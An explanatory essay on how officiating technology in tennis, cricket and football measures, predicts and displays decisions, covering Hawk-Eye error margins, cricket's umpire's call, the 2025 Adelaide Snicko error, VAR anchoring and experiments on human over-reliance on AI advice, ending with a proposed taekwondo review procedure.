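Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, describe Hawk-Eye, the tracking system that professional tennis introduced for reviews in 2006. Six to ten cameras film the court, and software locates the ball where the cameras' lines of sight cross, as the offside system does with a footballer's knee. The software then fits a smooth curve through the positions from successive frames, which limits how much an error in one position can affect the curve.

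The cameras will rarely catch the exact moment of the bounce. The average serve in Almog and colleagues' data travelled at 150 kilometres per hour, so even at 300 frames a second the ball would move about 14 centimetres between frames, or twice its own width. The landing point therefore has to be calculated from the fitted curve, although on the stadium screen it looks like a print that the ball left on the court.

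Hawk-Eye reports an average error of 3.6 millimetres. If this is the error measured across the line, the calculation used for close offsides gives the following chances that the display is right, though the graphic looks equally sharp each time:

| Distance out, as displayed | Chance that the ball was really out |
|---|---|
| 1 mm | 59% |
| 5 mm | 87% |
| 10 mm | 99% |

### Predicting a ball that never reached the wicket

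In cricket, the software also has to predict where the ball would have gone. A bowler tries to hit the wicket, three upright stumps with two small bails on top, and a batter defends it with a bat. Batters could protect the wicket by standing in the way, so the umpire can give a batter out "leg before wicket" (lbw) if the ball hits the batter's body without touching the bat first and would otherwise have hit the wicket. The ball must not have bounced outside the line of the wicket on the batter's leg side. If the batter was genuinely trying to hit the ball, it must also have struck the body in line with the wicket.

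Under the International Cricket Council (ICC) rules for the 2026 men's T20 World Cup, either side has 15 seconds to challenge an lbw decision. A third umpire, watching on screens, first checks that the delivery was legal and that the ball missed the bat. The tracking system then shows where the ball bounced, where it first hit the batter, and whether it would have hit the wicket. The last of these is a prediction, because the cameras filmed the ball's flight only up to the batter.

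A simplified calculation shows how errors grow in the prediction. Suppose the software measures the ball's sideways position just after the bounce (x₁) and again at the batter's pad (x₂), and extends a straight line to the stumps:

x at the stumps = x₂ + (D/L) × (x₂ − x₁)

L is the distance from the bounce to the pad, and D is the distance from the pad to the stumps. If each measurement has an independent typical error of σ, the typical error at the stumps is σ × √[(1 + D/L)² + (D/L)²]. With σ at 3 millimetres:

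| Bounce to pad | Pad to stumps | Typical error at the stumps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 1 m | 5 mm |
| 2 m | 2 m | 7 mm |
| 1 m | 2 m | 11 mm |
| 0.4 m | 2.5 m | 29 mm |

A real system uses many more than two positions, which makes the errors smaller, but a long prediction from a short observed path is still the hardest case. The ICC's rules allow for this only when the umpire said "not out". A predicted hit cannot overturn that decision if the ball struck the batter 3 metres or more from the stumps, or if it struck the batter between 2.5 and 3 metres away after travelling less than 40 centimetres from the bounce. If the umpire said "out", an equally long prediction can still overturn the decision by showing the ball missing the stumps.

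Sometimes the ball hits the batter before it bounces, so the cameras have no record of how high it would have bounced. The ICC then has the system show the path from directly above, and the on-field umpire judges the height. This is good design because the picture leaves out the bounce height, which the cameras did not measure.

In an ordinary lbw review, the animation shows the ball moving smoothly from the bounce to the pad and on to the stumps. Even if the path changes colour at the pad, the ball looks just as solid and ends at an exact spot on a stump. Viewers have often just watched real replays of the same delivery from behind the bowler, so they can easily mistake the animation for another recording.

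### The case for drawing the error

Collins and Evans argued in *You cannot be serious!* (2008) that Hawk-Eye could lead viewers to overestimate how well technology settles disagreements, because the display does not draw attention to measurement error. They wrote that viewers can easily take a reconstruction to show "exactly what really happened". They suggested ways to measure and display confidence levels and proposed attaching "health warnings" to the pictures.

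They did not want sports to give up the technology. Collins called Hawk-Eye "a great idea and a great machine" in Sports Video Group's *Professors Say Public Needs to Know Sports Dispute Technology Not Perfect* (2008), but wanted fans to know that it makes errors.

Viewers can tell from Hawk-Eye's published average error that the system is usually very accurate, but not how accurate it was on the ball they have just seen, which may have been faster or harder to see than most. The men's tennis tour treats Hawk-Eye's readings as the truth, according to Almog and colleagues. In cricket, the ICC makes some allowance for this uncertainty. It sometimes keeps the umpire's decision because of "the element of prediction involved with the technology", according to Cricfrenzy's *ICC cricket committee makes key changes to DRS review*.

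The ICC handles uncertainty through a rule and does not require it to be shown on screen. It forbids the third umpire to give answers "conveying likelihoods or probabilities". If the third umpire cannot decide with a high degree of confidence, the answer must be "inconclusive".

Line judges never announced their error rates, but spectators already know that people make mistakes, and they can see when a judge was badly placed or hesitated. A clean animation gives them no such clues, so there is more reason to disclose a machine's error rate. Broadcasters could supply a clue by drawing the predicted path as a cone that widens towards the stumps.

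### Umpire's call

Under cricket's "umpire's call" rule, the on-field umpire's decision stands when the tracking prediction is marginal. Suppose the tracking predicts that the centre of the ball would have passed 1 centimetre outside the edge of the leg stump. A men's ball is about 7.2 centimetres across, so 2.6 centimetres of it would still have hit the stump. The batter is out if the umpire gave them out and stays in if the umpire said "not out", although the animation is identical in both cases and shows the ball hitting the wicket.

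Moving the ball slightly changes the result:

| Predicted centre of the ball | Tracking result | If the umpire said "out" | If the umpire said "not out" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cm inside the stump's outer edge | Hitting | Out | Out |
| 1 cm outside | Umpire's call | Out | Not out |
| 3.7 cm outside | Missing | Not out | Not out |

Many viewers find the middle row absurd. They have just watched the ball hit the stumps in the graphic, and a batter who is given not out might have been out to an identical delivery under another umpire. The defence is that reviews exist to correct clear mistakes, and a marginal prediction is too weak to show that the umpire made one. Cricket's tolerance zone can favour either side, unlike football's, which always favours the attacker.

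This defence would be stronger if the zone matched the likely error. Hitting and missing are hardest to tell apart when the ball would just graze the stump, with its centre 3.6 centimetres outside the edge. Yet the whole zone lies on the hitting side of that point. With the 7-millimetre error from the earlier calculation, a ball predicted to miss by 1 millimetre has only about a 56% chance of missing, but that prediction overturns an "out" decision. A ball predicted to hit with nearly half its width is almost certain to hit, but a "not out" decision stands.

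The umpire's call zone is as wide as the ball's radius, however accurate the tracking is. Tripathi (2026), in *Key changes across formats with new ICC Playing Conditions*, reports that men's, women's and junior balls now have separate size limits. The women's ball is smaller, so umpire's call covers a slightly narrower band in women's cricket. According to Cricfrenzy, the ICC raised the top of the wicket zone so that the margin above the stumps would match the margin beside them. This change turned some umpire's call balls into definite hits without any improvement in the cameras.

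The rule can even preserve a decision the umpire never made. An umpire may give a batter out caught, and the review may then show that the ball missed the bat and hit the pad, so officials check for lbw. They used to start that check from "not out". As ThePrint explains, they now carry over the original "out", so a marginal prediction dismisses the batter lbw. But the umpire thought the ball had hit the bat, and may not have considered whether it would have gone on to hit the stumps.

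Under the World Cup rules, each team is allowed two unsuccessful reviews, and a review that fails only because of umpire's call does not count towards that limit. This is sensible, because the players may have been right, but it does not make the result easier to explain to the crowd.

### A sound trace needs a reader

During an lbw review, the third umpire has little to interpret once the tracking appears. A "not out" decision changes to "out" only if the tracking shows "hitting", and an "out" decision changes to "not out" only if it shows "missing" or an impact outside the line. The on-field umpire formally makes the final decision, but the procedure gives neither umpire a way to reject a path because it looks wrong. ICC's *Men's Test Match Appendix D Decision Review System (DRS)*, an older set of rules, lets the match referee withdraw an unreliable system altogether, which is a much bigger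 step than rejecting one path.

In cricket, a batter is out "caught" if the ball touches the bat, or a glove holding it, and a fielder catches it before it bounces. The lightest touches, or edges, are hard to see, so microphones at the stumps record the sound and software draws it as a line beside the video. An edge makes a short, sharp spike, but so can a bat brushing a pad or the ground, so the third umpire has to check what was touching what when the spike occurred.

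That comparison works only if the sound and video are aligned, as Cricket.one points out. At 100 frames a second, a ball travelling at 120 kilometres per hour moves 33 centimetres between frames, so a spike that is one frame late would appear when the ball is already well past the bat.

Umpires can overrule the trace. Walking Wicket describes a review in which the trace stayed flat as the ball passed the bat, but the replay showed a large deflection. The third umpire, Sharfuddoula, relied on the deflection and gave the batter out. He could do so because the video was strong evidence, which it often isn't for a fine edge.

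### The Adelaide error

On 17 December 2025, the first day of the third Ashes Test between Australia and England, the Australian batter Alex Carey had scored 72 when England appealed for a catch behind the wicket. The on-field umpire, Ahsan Raza, said "not out", and England asked for a review. The match used Real-Time Snickometer, or Snicko, a sound-based system run by BBG Sports.

SuperSport reports that the microphones picked up a clear sound, but the spike on the trace came before the ball passed the bat. The third umpire, Chris Gaffaney, quickly upheld the decision, according to Sky Sports, and CricTracker's *Ashes 2025-26* adds that he cited a visible gap between bat and ball. This was a reasonable reading of the evidence he had, because if the sound and pictures were in sync, the noise could not have come from the ball touching the bat.

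They did not match. Carey told reporters that evening he thought he had hit the ball, and BBG Sports then accepted responsibility. In a statement quoted in Wisden's *Alex Carey gets a reprieve from Snicko during his maiden Test century*, the company concluded that its operator "must have selected the incorrect stump mic for audio processing". The audio had come from the bowler's end, about 20 metres from the stumps behind Carey.

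The extra distance alone cannot explain the error. Sound takes about 0.05 seconds longer to reach the far microphone. That delay would make the spike late, but this one was early. Presumably the system also applied the wrong timing correction when it matched the sound to the pictures.

BBG Sports inferred the mistake from Carey's admission. Most reviews have no such independent evidence, and if the batter keeps quiet the company has no reason to look again, so similar errors could have gone unnoticed in other matches. Gaffaney did have one possible clue. A clear noise needs a source, so if nothing in the pictures could have made a sound at the moment of the spike, the spike was probably in the wrong place. But he would have had to doubt the display's alignment while the procedure directed his attention to the bat and ball.

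Carey added 34 more runs before he was out for 106 (RNZ, 2025). The match referee restored England's lost review the next morning, which the rules allow after a technical failure, but the decision and the runs stood.

The error also damaged confidence in later traces. Roller (2025), in *'Snicko needs to be sacked'*, describes two more disputes on the second day. In the first, Gaffaney ruled after consulting Snicko that the ball had hit the helmet of England's Jamie Smith, but the Australians were sure it had hit his glove. Two overs later, Gaffaney gave Smith out on a spike that came one frame after the ball had passed the bat, within the accepted margin. Former Australia captain Ricky Ponting said umpires had told people they could not trust the system. If so, they now risked rejecting accurate traces as well as accepting misleading ones.

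### Who pays for the better microphone

Australia's host broadcaster chose and paid for Snicko. InDaily's *‘Careers are on the line’* (2025) describes UltraEdge, the rival system from Hawk-Eye's makers, as more accurate and more expensive, and reports that every country except Australia and New Zealand used it. The Australian players' union wanted the ICC or the national boards to pay instead of the broadcasters. Its complaint makes sense, since wrong decisions hurt the players, but the broadcaster choosing the system has to weigh its cost against other spending.

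Snicko stayed in use for the remaining Tests in Melbourne and Sydney, according to Particle.news' *Starc Urges ICC to Fund a Single DRS Provider*, while the Australian and English boards planned to lobby the ICC for a common standard. Roller notes that new protocols or systems would need approval from two ICC committees.

In October 2026, New Zealand used a third system, Sonic, for its home series against India. IANS's *'Sonic' technology to be part of DRS for first time* (2026) reports that it passed extensive tests and independent assessment in consultation with the ICC, though the approval covers only that series. The announcement gives no error rates. A useful test would include deliberately misaligned traces to see whether third umpires notice them. A simpler safeguard would be to label the microphone on the umpire's screen and show the signals from both ends together.

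### Tennis officials under review

When tennis introduced Hawk-Eye reviews, up to nine line judges still called each ball in or out, and a chair umpire could overrule them. Players received two or three challenges per set and kept a challenge if it succeeded. After a challenge, the stadium screen showed the ball's path and landing point, and the officials had to accept the result. The overlay showed everyone present why a call was corrected, but nobody used it to check whether Hawk-Eye was right.

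Almog and colleagues studied how this changed the officials' own calls, using data on 698 men's singles matches from around 2006. In 109 matches, Hawk-Eye had recorded the ball but players could not yet challenge, so the researchers could check officials' calls against Hawk-Eye both before and after challenges began. They reconstructed the original calls from challenge records and from how each point continued. For example, if a ball landed out and the players hit at least three more shots, the officials must have called it in.

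The officials made these calls without seeing Hawk-Eye's answer or any graphic, so the study measures the effect of being checked by a machine, not of seeing an overlay.

With review available, officials became more willing to call close balls in. Mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25% without review, for balls that landed up to 20 millimetres out. Mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points for balls that landed up to 20 millimetres inside the line. Almog and colleagues suggest that officials were avoiding wrong "out" calls because these are more awkward to correct. Overturning a wrong "in" call normally settles the point, but a wrong "out" call has already stopped play, so the chair umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it.

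For every 100 balls within 100 millimetres of the line, the unadjusted totals were:

| | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken "in" calls | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| Mistaken "out" calls | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| Mistakes corrected after a challenge | None | 3.5 |
| Mistakes left standing | 13.9 | 9.0 |

Officials' first calls had an error rate 1.1 percentage points lower when a machine could correct them, after adjustment for differences between matches. That difference could be chance, but overall there was no sign that review made officials careless. On serves within 20 millimetres of the line, however, their error rate rose by 7.3 points.

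Tournaments did not adopt reviews at random, so other factors may have contributed to the shift. When Almog and colleagues compared only tournaments that appeared in both periods, the difference between the changes just outside and just inside the line fell from 14.5 points to 10.2 and was no longer statistically significant. Officials' behavior within matches supports the main explanation. After Hawk-Eye publicly reversed a call, their later close calls shifted away from that kind of mistake, especially if it was a wrong "out".

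### When the machine makes the first call

Even with reviews available, players left about two-thirds of mistaken "in" calls and more than three-quarters of mistaken "out" calls uncorrected. Automated line calling avoids these missed corrections by having the system call every ball. In 2025, Wimbledon replaced its line judges with it, and the men's tour adopted it across its events. A recorded voice now calls "out" almost at once. Players have no human call to challenge, and a replay graphic only shows the same measurement the system used to make its call.

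Overruling line judges with such systems replaces one source of error with another, as Collins and his colleagues object in Cardiff University's account of their book *Bad Call*. However, the new source appears to be much smaller. By Hawk-Eye's measurements, officials were wrong on about a third of balls within 20 millimetres of the line before reviews began. On the assumptions used earlier for the 3.6-millimetre error, Hawk-Eye would put about 9% of those balls on the wrong side of the line.

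The loss of the line judges matters more when the system fails completely. During a Wimbledon match between Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova and Sonay Kartal in July 2025, staff had switched off part of the system by mistake. A shot by Kartal landed clearly out, no call came, and the chair umpire had the point replayed instead of awarding it to Pavlyuchenkova. The system stays silent when a ball is in, so at first the failure sounded the same to the players and umpire as a good ball.

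## Anchoring: the pitch-side monitor and the order in which evidence is shown

A football referee at the pitch-side monitor still has to make a decision, unlike a tennis umpire once the system has called a ball out. But the referee arrives knowing that a colleague suspects a mistake, and that colleague picked the first replay on the screen. Most of these reviews involve no AI call, but they are relevant to overlays because a taekwondo juror who reads "valid head kick" before watching the video similarly learns of a judgement before seeing the evidence.

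### What a 95% overturn rate can show

Walker, Staniforth and colleagues (2026), in *Psychology at the screen*, went through match reports for 1,520 English Premier League matches over four seasons, starting with 2021–22, and found 250 monitor reviews. Referees changed their decision in 233 of these and kept it in 12. In the other five, they had not seen the incident, so they had no decision to change. Excluding those five, the overturn rate was 95.1%.

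A rate that high looks like obedience. But a referee who always obeyed the VAR would have overturned all 245 decisions, so the 12 refusals rule out complete obedience, and they rule out little else. Suppose that 95 of every 100 referrals are justified. One referee judges every replay correctly. Another barely looks at the screen and agrees with the VAR 19 times in 20, whatever it shows:

| | Judges every replay correctly | Agrees 19 times in 20 regardless |
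|---|---|---|
| Justified referrals accepted (of 95) | 95 | About 90 |
| Mistaken referrals accepted (of 5) | 0 | About 5 |
| Decisions overturned (of 100) | 95 | 95 |
| Correct final decisions (of 100) | 100 | About 90 |

Both referees have the same overturn rate, but the second gets about ten more decisions wrong. Researchers would need to know which referrals were mistaken to tell the two referees apart. At this error rate, four Premier League seasons would contain about a dozen mistaken referrals, too few to measure a referee's resistance to them well, even if somebody could identify them all.

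There is good reason to expect a high rate even without anchoring, because VARs may intervene only for a "clear and obvious error" or a serious missed incident. In an earlier study that Walker and colleagues cite, Jochim Spitz and others counted 9,732 VAR checks in 2,195 matches, of which 795 led to a monitor review. An official who refers only one check in 12 ought to be right about most of those referrals. The same study found that accuracy rose from 92.1% to 98.3% with the VAR, but it left out incidents on which its panel of referees disagreed, where a referee would have the weakest grounds for resisting a colleague.

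Walker and colleagues also tested for outside influences such as the score, crowd size and the time of the incident. They found no significant effect, but with only 12 refusals they were unlikely to detect one. They suggest that home supporters near the monitor might sway the referee, because nine of the 12 refusals concerned the home team. Chance alone would give about seven, since 60% of all the reviews concerned the home team.

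Dutch matches offer a better hint that referees sometimes resist the VAR's influence. *Who Rules in Times of the Video Assistant Referee?* (Garretsen, Stoker and colleagues, 2024) analysed 531 matches from the top Dutch league, which averaged about one VAR intervention each. Less experienced VARs recommended more reviews, about 0.27 more per match for every ten years' less experience. Referees also kept their original decision more often when these VARs were on duty.

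Garretsen and colleagues conclude that inexperienced VARs make more mistaken recommendations. If so, referees were rejecting at least some of those recommendations on the evidence. The gap in rank between the two officials made no difference, which counts against the alternative explanation that referees take junior colleagues less seriously. The study had no independent verdict on the incidents, so it cannot show how many mistaken recommendations the referees accepted.

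### How two officials reach one decision

The International Football Association Board (IFAB), which writes the laws of football, requires in its *Video Assistant Referee (VAR) protocol* that the referee first make a decision as if there were no VAR. The VAR checks the footage and tells the referee about any probable clear error, then describes what the replays show. For matters of judgement, such as the intensity of a foul, the referee normally goes to the pitch-side monitor to watch the replays. The VAR selects the best angle and replay speed, but the referee can ask for others.

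Before the first picture appears, the referee has already heard that there is probably an error and what it looks like. But the rules favour the original decision, which stands unless the review clearly shows it was wrong. The referee therefore has two anchors, one from the pitch and one from the earpiece, and we can't tell from the overturn rate how much each influences the final decision.

IFAB gives the final decision to the referee alone, but *The Interactional Accomplishment of Refereeing Decisions in VAR Protocols* (2026) examines live reviews as decisions that the referee and the VAR make together. This collaboration arguably begins before they speak. Karanasios, Upreti and Iannacci (2026) explain in *VAR was supposed to take the messy human element out of refereeing* that Pierluigi Collina, FIFA's head of refereeing, expects VARs to adjust to how each match is being refereed, so the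 VAR should allow strong contact if the referee has been allowing it.

A VAR considering a referral has to predict what the on-field referee would think of the tackle. The referee then looks at a picture that someone chose with that prediction in mind. When the VAR and the referee agree, a spectator may count two opinions in favour of the decision, but the referee's opinion partly depends on the VAR's.

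The wording of a referral could also affect the referee's decision. A referee who hears "Possible red card, studs on the ankle" has a sanction and a reason to look for, while one who hears "Please look at the tackle" has neither. Researchers could test this by showing referees the same clips after each message and comparing their decisions, including on clips where a red card would be wrong.

The choice of where a clip starts can also influence the answer. Angela Schneider and Guanpeng Zhou discuss two cases from the 2026 World Cup in a July article published by Western University. In the first, Egypt had a goal against Argentina disallowed because an Egyptian player had stepped on an opponent's foot more than 80 metres from where the goal was scored. Two former referees disagreed about whether the incident was part of the move that led to the goal.

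In the second, officials disallowed a Norwegian goal against England because Erling Haaland had pushed Elliot Anderson over as a corner was being taken. The two had been jostling beforehand, but the review did not appear to cover that. A longer clip might have shown a contest between two players rather than one offender. Schneider and Zhou do not say that either decision was wrong. They propose that the referee's original call should define what the replay has to settle.

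Automatic cueing in taekwondo could save jurors much of their search time, but it carries the same risk. Software that starts the clip when the foot nears the helmet may cut out the earlier movement of a blocking arm, leaving jurors with an accurate but incomplete replay.

### Slow motion can change the sanction without changing accuracy

IFAB tells officials to use slow motion for facts, such as the point of contact, and normal speed to judge how intense a challenge was. *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* (Spitz, Moors and colleagues, 2018) tested whether video speed affected the decisions of 88 elite referees from five European countries. Each referee judged 60 tackles, half in real time and half at quarter speed, and saw each clip once. Two former international referees had decided the correct sanctions, with UEFA's chief refereeing officer settling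 disagreements.

The referees matched the panel on 63% of the slow clips and 61% of the real-time ones, a difference that could easily be chance. But they gave harsher punishments in slow motion. Spitz and colleagues report the result as coefficients in a statistical model, which give these approximate probabilities for a typical referee and a typical tackle:

| Panel's decision | What the referee does | Real time | Slow motion |
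|---|---|---|---|
| No card | Shows a card | 51% | 72% |
| Yellow card | Shows a red card | 6% | 13% |
| Red card | Shows a red card | 41% | 63% |

Slow motion made referees more likely to send off players who deserved it, but also more likely to punish players too severely. Its effect on accuracy therefore depends on the mix of tackles. The experiment contained 18 red-card tackles and only six that deserved no card. With more harmless tackles, slow motion would have looked worse.

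The comparison has two weaknesses. The slow clips lasted about 12 seconds and the real-time ones about three, so the referees also had longer to look at the slow ones. The panel that set the correct answers could also watch both versions, which might have made its own decisions harsher.

Mather and Breivik (2020), in *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?*, found a different pattern among 80 English professional officials. Each official saw two clips of an incident before judging the contact, the intent and the sanction. In slow motion they judged yellow-card incidents less severely than in real time, and red-card incidents more severely. Overall, they called 54% of incidents deliberate in slow motion and 56% in real time, so there was no sign that slow motion generally biased them towards seeing intent.

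Part of the disagreement may come from how the two teams cut their clips. Spitz and colleagues showed the same action at both speeds. Mather and Breivik's clips all lasted six seconds, so a real-time clip showed six seconds of play and a slow-motion clip showed only a second and a half. Mather and Breivik's comparison is closer to what a VAR sees, but it mixes the effects of speed and context. Breivik worked for the body that runs refereeing in English professional football.

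In their experiment, some officials saw the slow clip first and others saw the real-time clip first. The order hardly changed their judgments of intent or their choice of sanction, but those who started with slow motion judged the contact to be heavier. This supports showing full speed first when the question is how hard a kick or tackle landed, but gives little reason to worry about order otherwise. Nobody had told these officials that a colleague suspected an error, so the experiment did not test how a referral itself affects judgment.

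Neither experiment tested still frames. A still can show whether a boot was on an ankle, but it can't show speed, and whoever selects it can choose the moment that looks worst. Stills can also fail to show the contact, as they did for seven of the nine disputed kicks from the Paris taekwondo competition. It seems sensible to use stills, like slow motion, only to judge position, although that is an inference from experiments on moving video.

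### Deciding before the AI does

Football referees already make a decision before a review. A reviewer who receives an AI call together with the replay does not, and the obvious remedy is to ask for a decision first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two related designs with 199 people recruited online. Participants had to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a photograph of a meal and choose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

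Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a note of its confidence. Others had to make their own choice first, click a button to request the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it. Buçinca and colleagues call these last three designs "cognitive forcing", because they are meant to make people think. The figures below concern finding the right ingredient:

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
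|---|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Wrong AI answers accepted | None shown | 64% | 48% |
| "I would like to use this system frequently", out of 5 | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| "The system was complex", out of 5 | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Forcing people to think cut over-reliance by a quarter, but they still did much worse when the AI was wrong than people who had never seen its answer. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer having people judge first over simply delaying the AI's answer.

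Overall accuracy was almost the same with either kind of display, so people in the forcing designs must have made less use of the AI's right answers. The averages imply that they were correct on roughly 67% of the questions the AI got right, compared with 72% when the advice appeared immediately. On those figures, forcing improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. The estimate is rough, but a federation should expect some loss of accuracy when the AI is right. Judging first therefore suits disputed head kicks better than calls that the system almost always gets right.

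People found the forcing designs more complex. They also rated them slightly lower for trust and preference, but these differences were not significant. Across all the designs, people who trusted the AI more accepted more of its wrong answers about the ingredient.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher, 2022) reports an experiment that compared showing radiologists AI advice at the start with showing it after they had made a provisional decision. Asking for the provisional decision did not add to the total time, but radiologists who judged first found the AI less useful. They may have been right, if they had already seen what it pointed out, or they may have been defending their first answer.

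*Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports a more direct test of order. Among 312 people, estimates were closer to an anchor shown before the relevant information than to one shown after it. The paper reports an effect of 0.52 standard deviations, but its averages imply nearly 0.8, and because of this discrepancy it adds only weak support.

### Advice on request

A button that reveals the AI call only when the reviewer wants it would save time on easy decisions. The football experiment with four forms of VARS assistance included this option, but the reported results don't include a comparison with the other three. The little evidence on who presses the button comes from other research.

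In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people asked for AI advice much less often when money depended on their answers. They were also more willing to override the advice, and they became more accurate when it was available. If referees behaved similarly, they would use a button for requesting AI advice least at the biggest events. That would limit over-reliance but leave some of their own mistakes uncorrected.

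The same paper also found that people rarely declined to answer when they had AI advice. With no money at stake, they declined in 35% of cases without advice and in 1% with it. Putting money at stake raised the 1% only to 7%. Cricket's third umpire is supposed to answer "inconclusive" when the evidence is too weak, and a taekwondo jury needs the same freedom when no camera shows the contact. An AI call may remove a reviewer's doubt without adding any evidence, so reviewers should have a chance to record that doubt before they see the call.

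### What a countdown does

Most of these experiments let people take their time. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) gave people logic puzzles about choosing a medicine for a sick alien. People saw the AI's recommendation and explanation either before or after giving their own answer. In an experiment with 316 people, those under time pressure answered faster and over-relied on the AI more when they saw its input first. People without time pressure showed no such difference.

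In another experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched time pressure on and off. People who had worked under time pressure mostly behaved the same way after it was removed. If jurors do the same, practising with a five-second target could make them hurry even in a final where they had longer. Over-reliance was also fairly stable, in that a person's rate in the first half of a session predicted their rate in the second. A federation could therefore use practice clips with known answers to identify referees who need more training to avoid over-relying on the system.

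In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in an image. The experts judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, judged them again with an AI estimate. Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown, a time limit close to those in sport.

The countdown increased the weight the experts gave the AI from 0.41 to 0.48. If the AI's estimate was 20 points higher, the expert's final answer rose by about eight points without the countdown and almost ten with it. This strategy worked reasonably well on average, as the experts' typical error under the countdown fell from 15.3 percentage points alone to 12.2 with the AI. Moving halfway towards an adviser is reasonable when the adviser is about as accurate as you are. The experts also moved towards the AI's inaccurate estimates, but less strongly.

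The clinically important threshold was 25%, the minimum for a genetic test. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), an expert who had been on the correct side of it alone joined the AI on the wrong side. In 29 others, the AI led an expert from the wrong side to the correct one. The countdown did not make harmful switches more frequent, but the estimates in those cases were further from the truth, with an error of 27.8 points compared with 19.4 without it.

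No group repeated the task without the AI, so some experts may have changed their minds for other reasons during those two weeks. The AI's estimate always appeared with example images and markings on the cells it had detected, so the experiment shows how a countdown affects reliance on an AI call with an overlay, but not what the overlay contributes. More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less, which is encouraging for senior referees.

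### Making a mistake cheap to find

Methods that force people to think treat over-reliance as a failure of attention, but Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, see it more as a choice about effort. If checking the AI's answer takes as much work as doing the task alone, many people will accept the answer without checking. An explanation should help when it makes checking much easier.

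Five experiments tested this with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI that was right 80% of the time suggested an exit. In some conditions it also highlighted the path, and when the AI was wrong, that path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could find the mistake.

The highlighted path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which had 50 squares on each side, but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did not help, because following them was nearly as much work as solving the maze. Offering 50 cents per correct answer instead of one cent also made people accept fewer wrong suggestions.

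Vasconcelos and colleagues then coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. Over-reliance fell to zero, but only 15 people saw this version, and together they made about 45 decisions on wrong suggestions. A sports system could rarely do the same, because software that can locate its own error could correct the answer instead of highlighting the mistake.

The ordinary highlighted path is a better model for sport. It worked because the picture contained something that could prove the AI wrong. Similarly, a viewer can see when an offside line sits on the wrong defender, and can check a list of fencing movements if it gives the frame in which each one began. A heatmap over a foot and helmet contains nothing that could prove the AI wrong. The theory also predicts little benefit where the evidence is missing, because no graphic can make a contact easy to check if neither camera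 filmed it.

Newer work suggests that extra information often changes how much AI advice people accept without improving their judgement. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared a single AI verdict with richer displays. Adding separate advice for each type of input, along with explanations, raised appropriate reliance from 61.8% to 66.9%. People accepted more advice but did not get better at telling right advice from wrong. The score rose because about two-thirds of their overrides had rejected correct advice. With a less accurate AI, the same change could have lowered the score.

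Evidence on whether showing an AI's confidence helps people is mixed. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), seeing the AI's confidence helped people follow its right suggestions and reject its wrong ones, while text explanations had little effect. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant benefit from adding a confidence message to an explanation.

### One review in 20 seconds

Take the spinning head kick again, and suppose that the rules give the jury 20 seconds from the moment the clip is ready. The opponent may have got a forearm in the way, and the AI call is "valid head kick" with 88% confidence. One possible sequence is:

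| Seconds | What the jurors do | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Watch one second of play at full speed from two cameras, twice | Partial: contact looked heavier to football officials who saw slow motion first |
| 4–8 | Watch the half-second kick at quarter speed from both cameras | Inference: slow motion should show more clearly where the foot and forearm went |
| 8–10 | Separately enter "scores", "does not score" or "cannot tell" | Experiments in other fields, with a cost when the AI is right |
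| 10–11 | See the AI call and its confidence | Mixed evidence for showing confidence |
| 11–15 | Watch the slow replay again with the overlay | Good only for overlays that can expose a mistake |
| 15–19 | Switch off the graphics and watch it once more | Inference |
| 19–20 | Enter the final decision | None needed |

Suppose two of the three jurors enter "does not score" because the opponent's head hardly moved. The AI then calls a score, and the overlay colours the foot and the helmet. The same colouring would fit a blocked kick, so it gives them no reason to change their minds. When they turn the overlay off, they see the forearm it had partly covered and reject the call. In another review, the skeleton might help them find a moment when the second camera shows the helmet jerk sideways. They would then have a reason to change their decision, and they could point to it on the raw video.

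None of these experiments tested a switch for removing graphics. The argument for one is that an overlay can hide part of the evidence, and that jurors should be able to find the decisive fact without the colour. The switch adds four seconds, and jurors in a hurry may not use it. Making the graphics disappear automatically would solve that problem, but jurors who wanted to study them would have less time.

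The suggestion that jurors enter their answers separately is also an inference. Doing so should stop the most senior juror from anchoring the others. It would also give the federation a record of how often jurors switched to a wrong AI call, at least on clips where other evidence established what happened.

The full sequence is slower than the 4.6-second average in Fujairah. At the Paris rate of reviews, it would take about 21 minutes a day on one court, compared with five minutes at the Fujairah speed and about an hour and a half with ordinary replay. The jury could save time by stopping at 11 seconds whenever its provisional answers matched the AI call, but then nobody would recheck calls that the jurors and the AI had both got wrong.

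A trial could compare this sequence with one in which the AI call and overlay appear at the start. Both groups of jurors should have the full 20 seconds. Otherwise those who judged first might do better only because they had longer to look.
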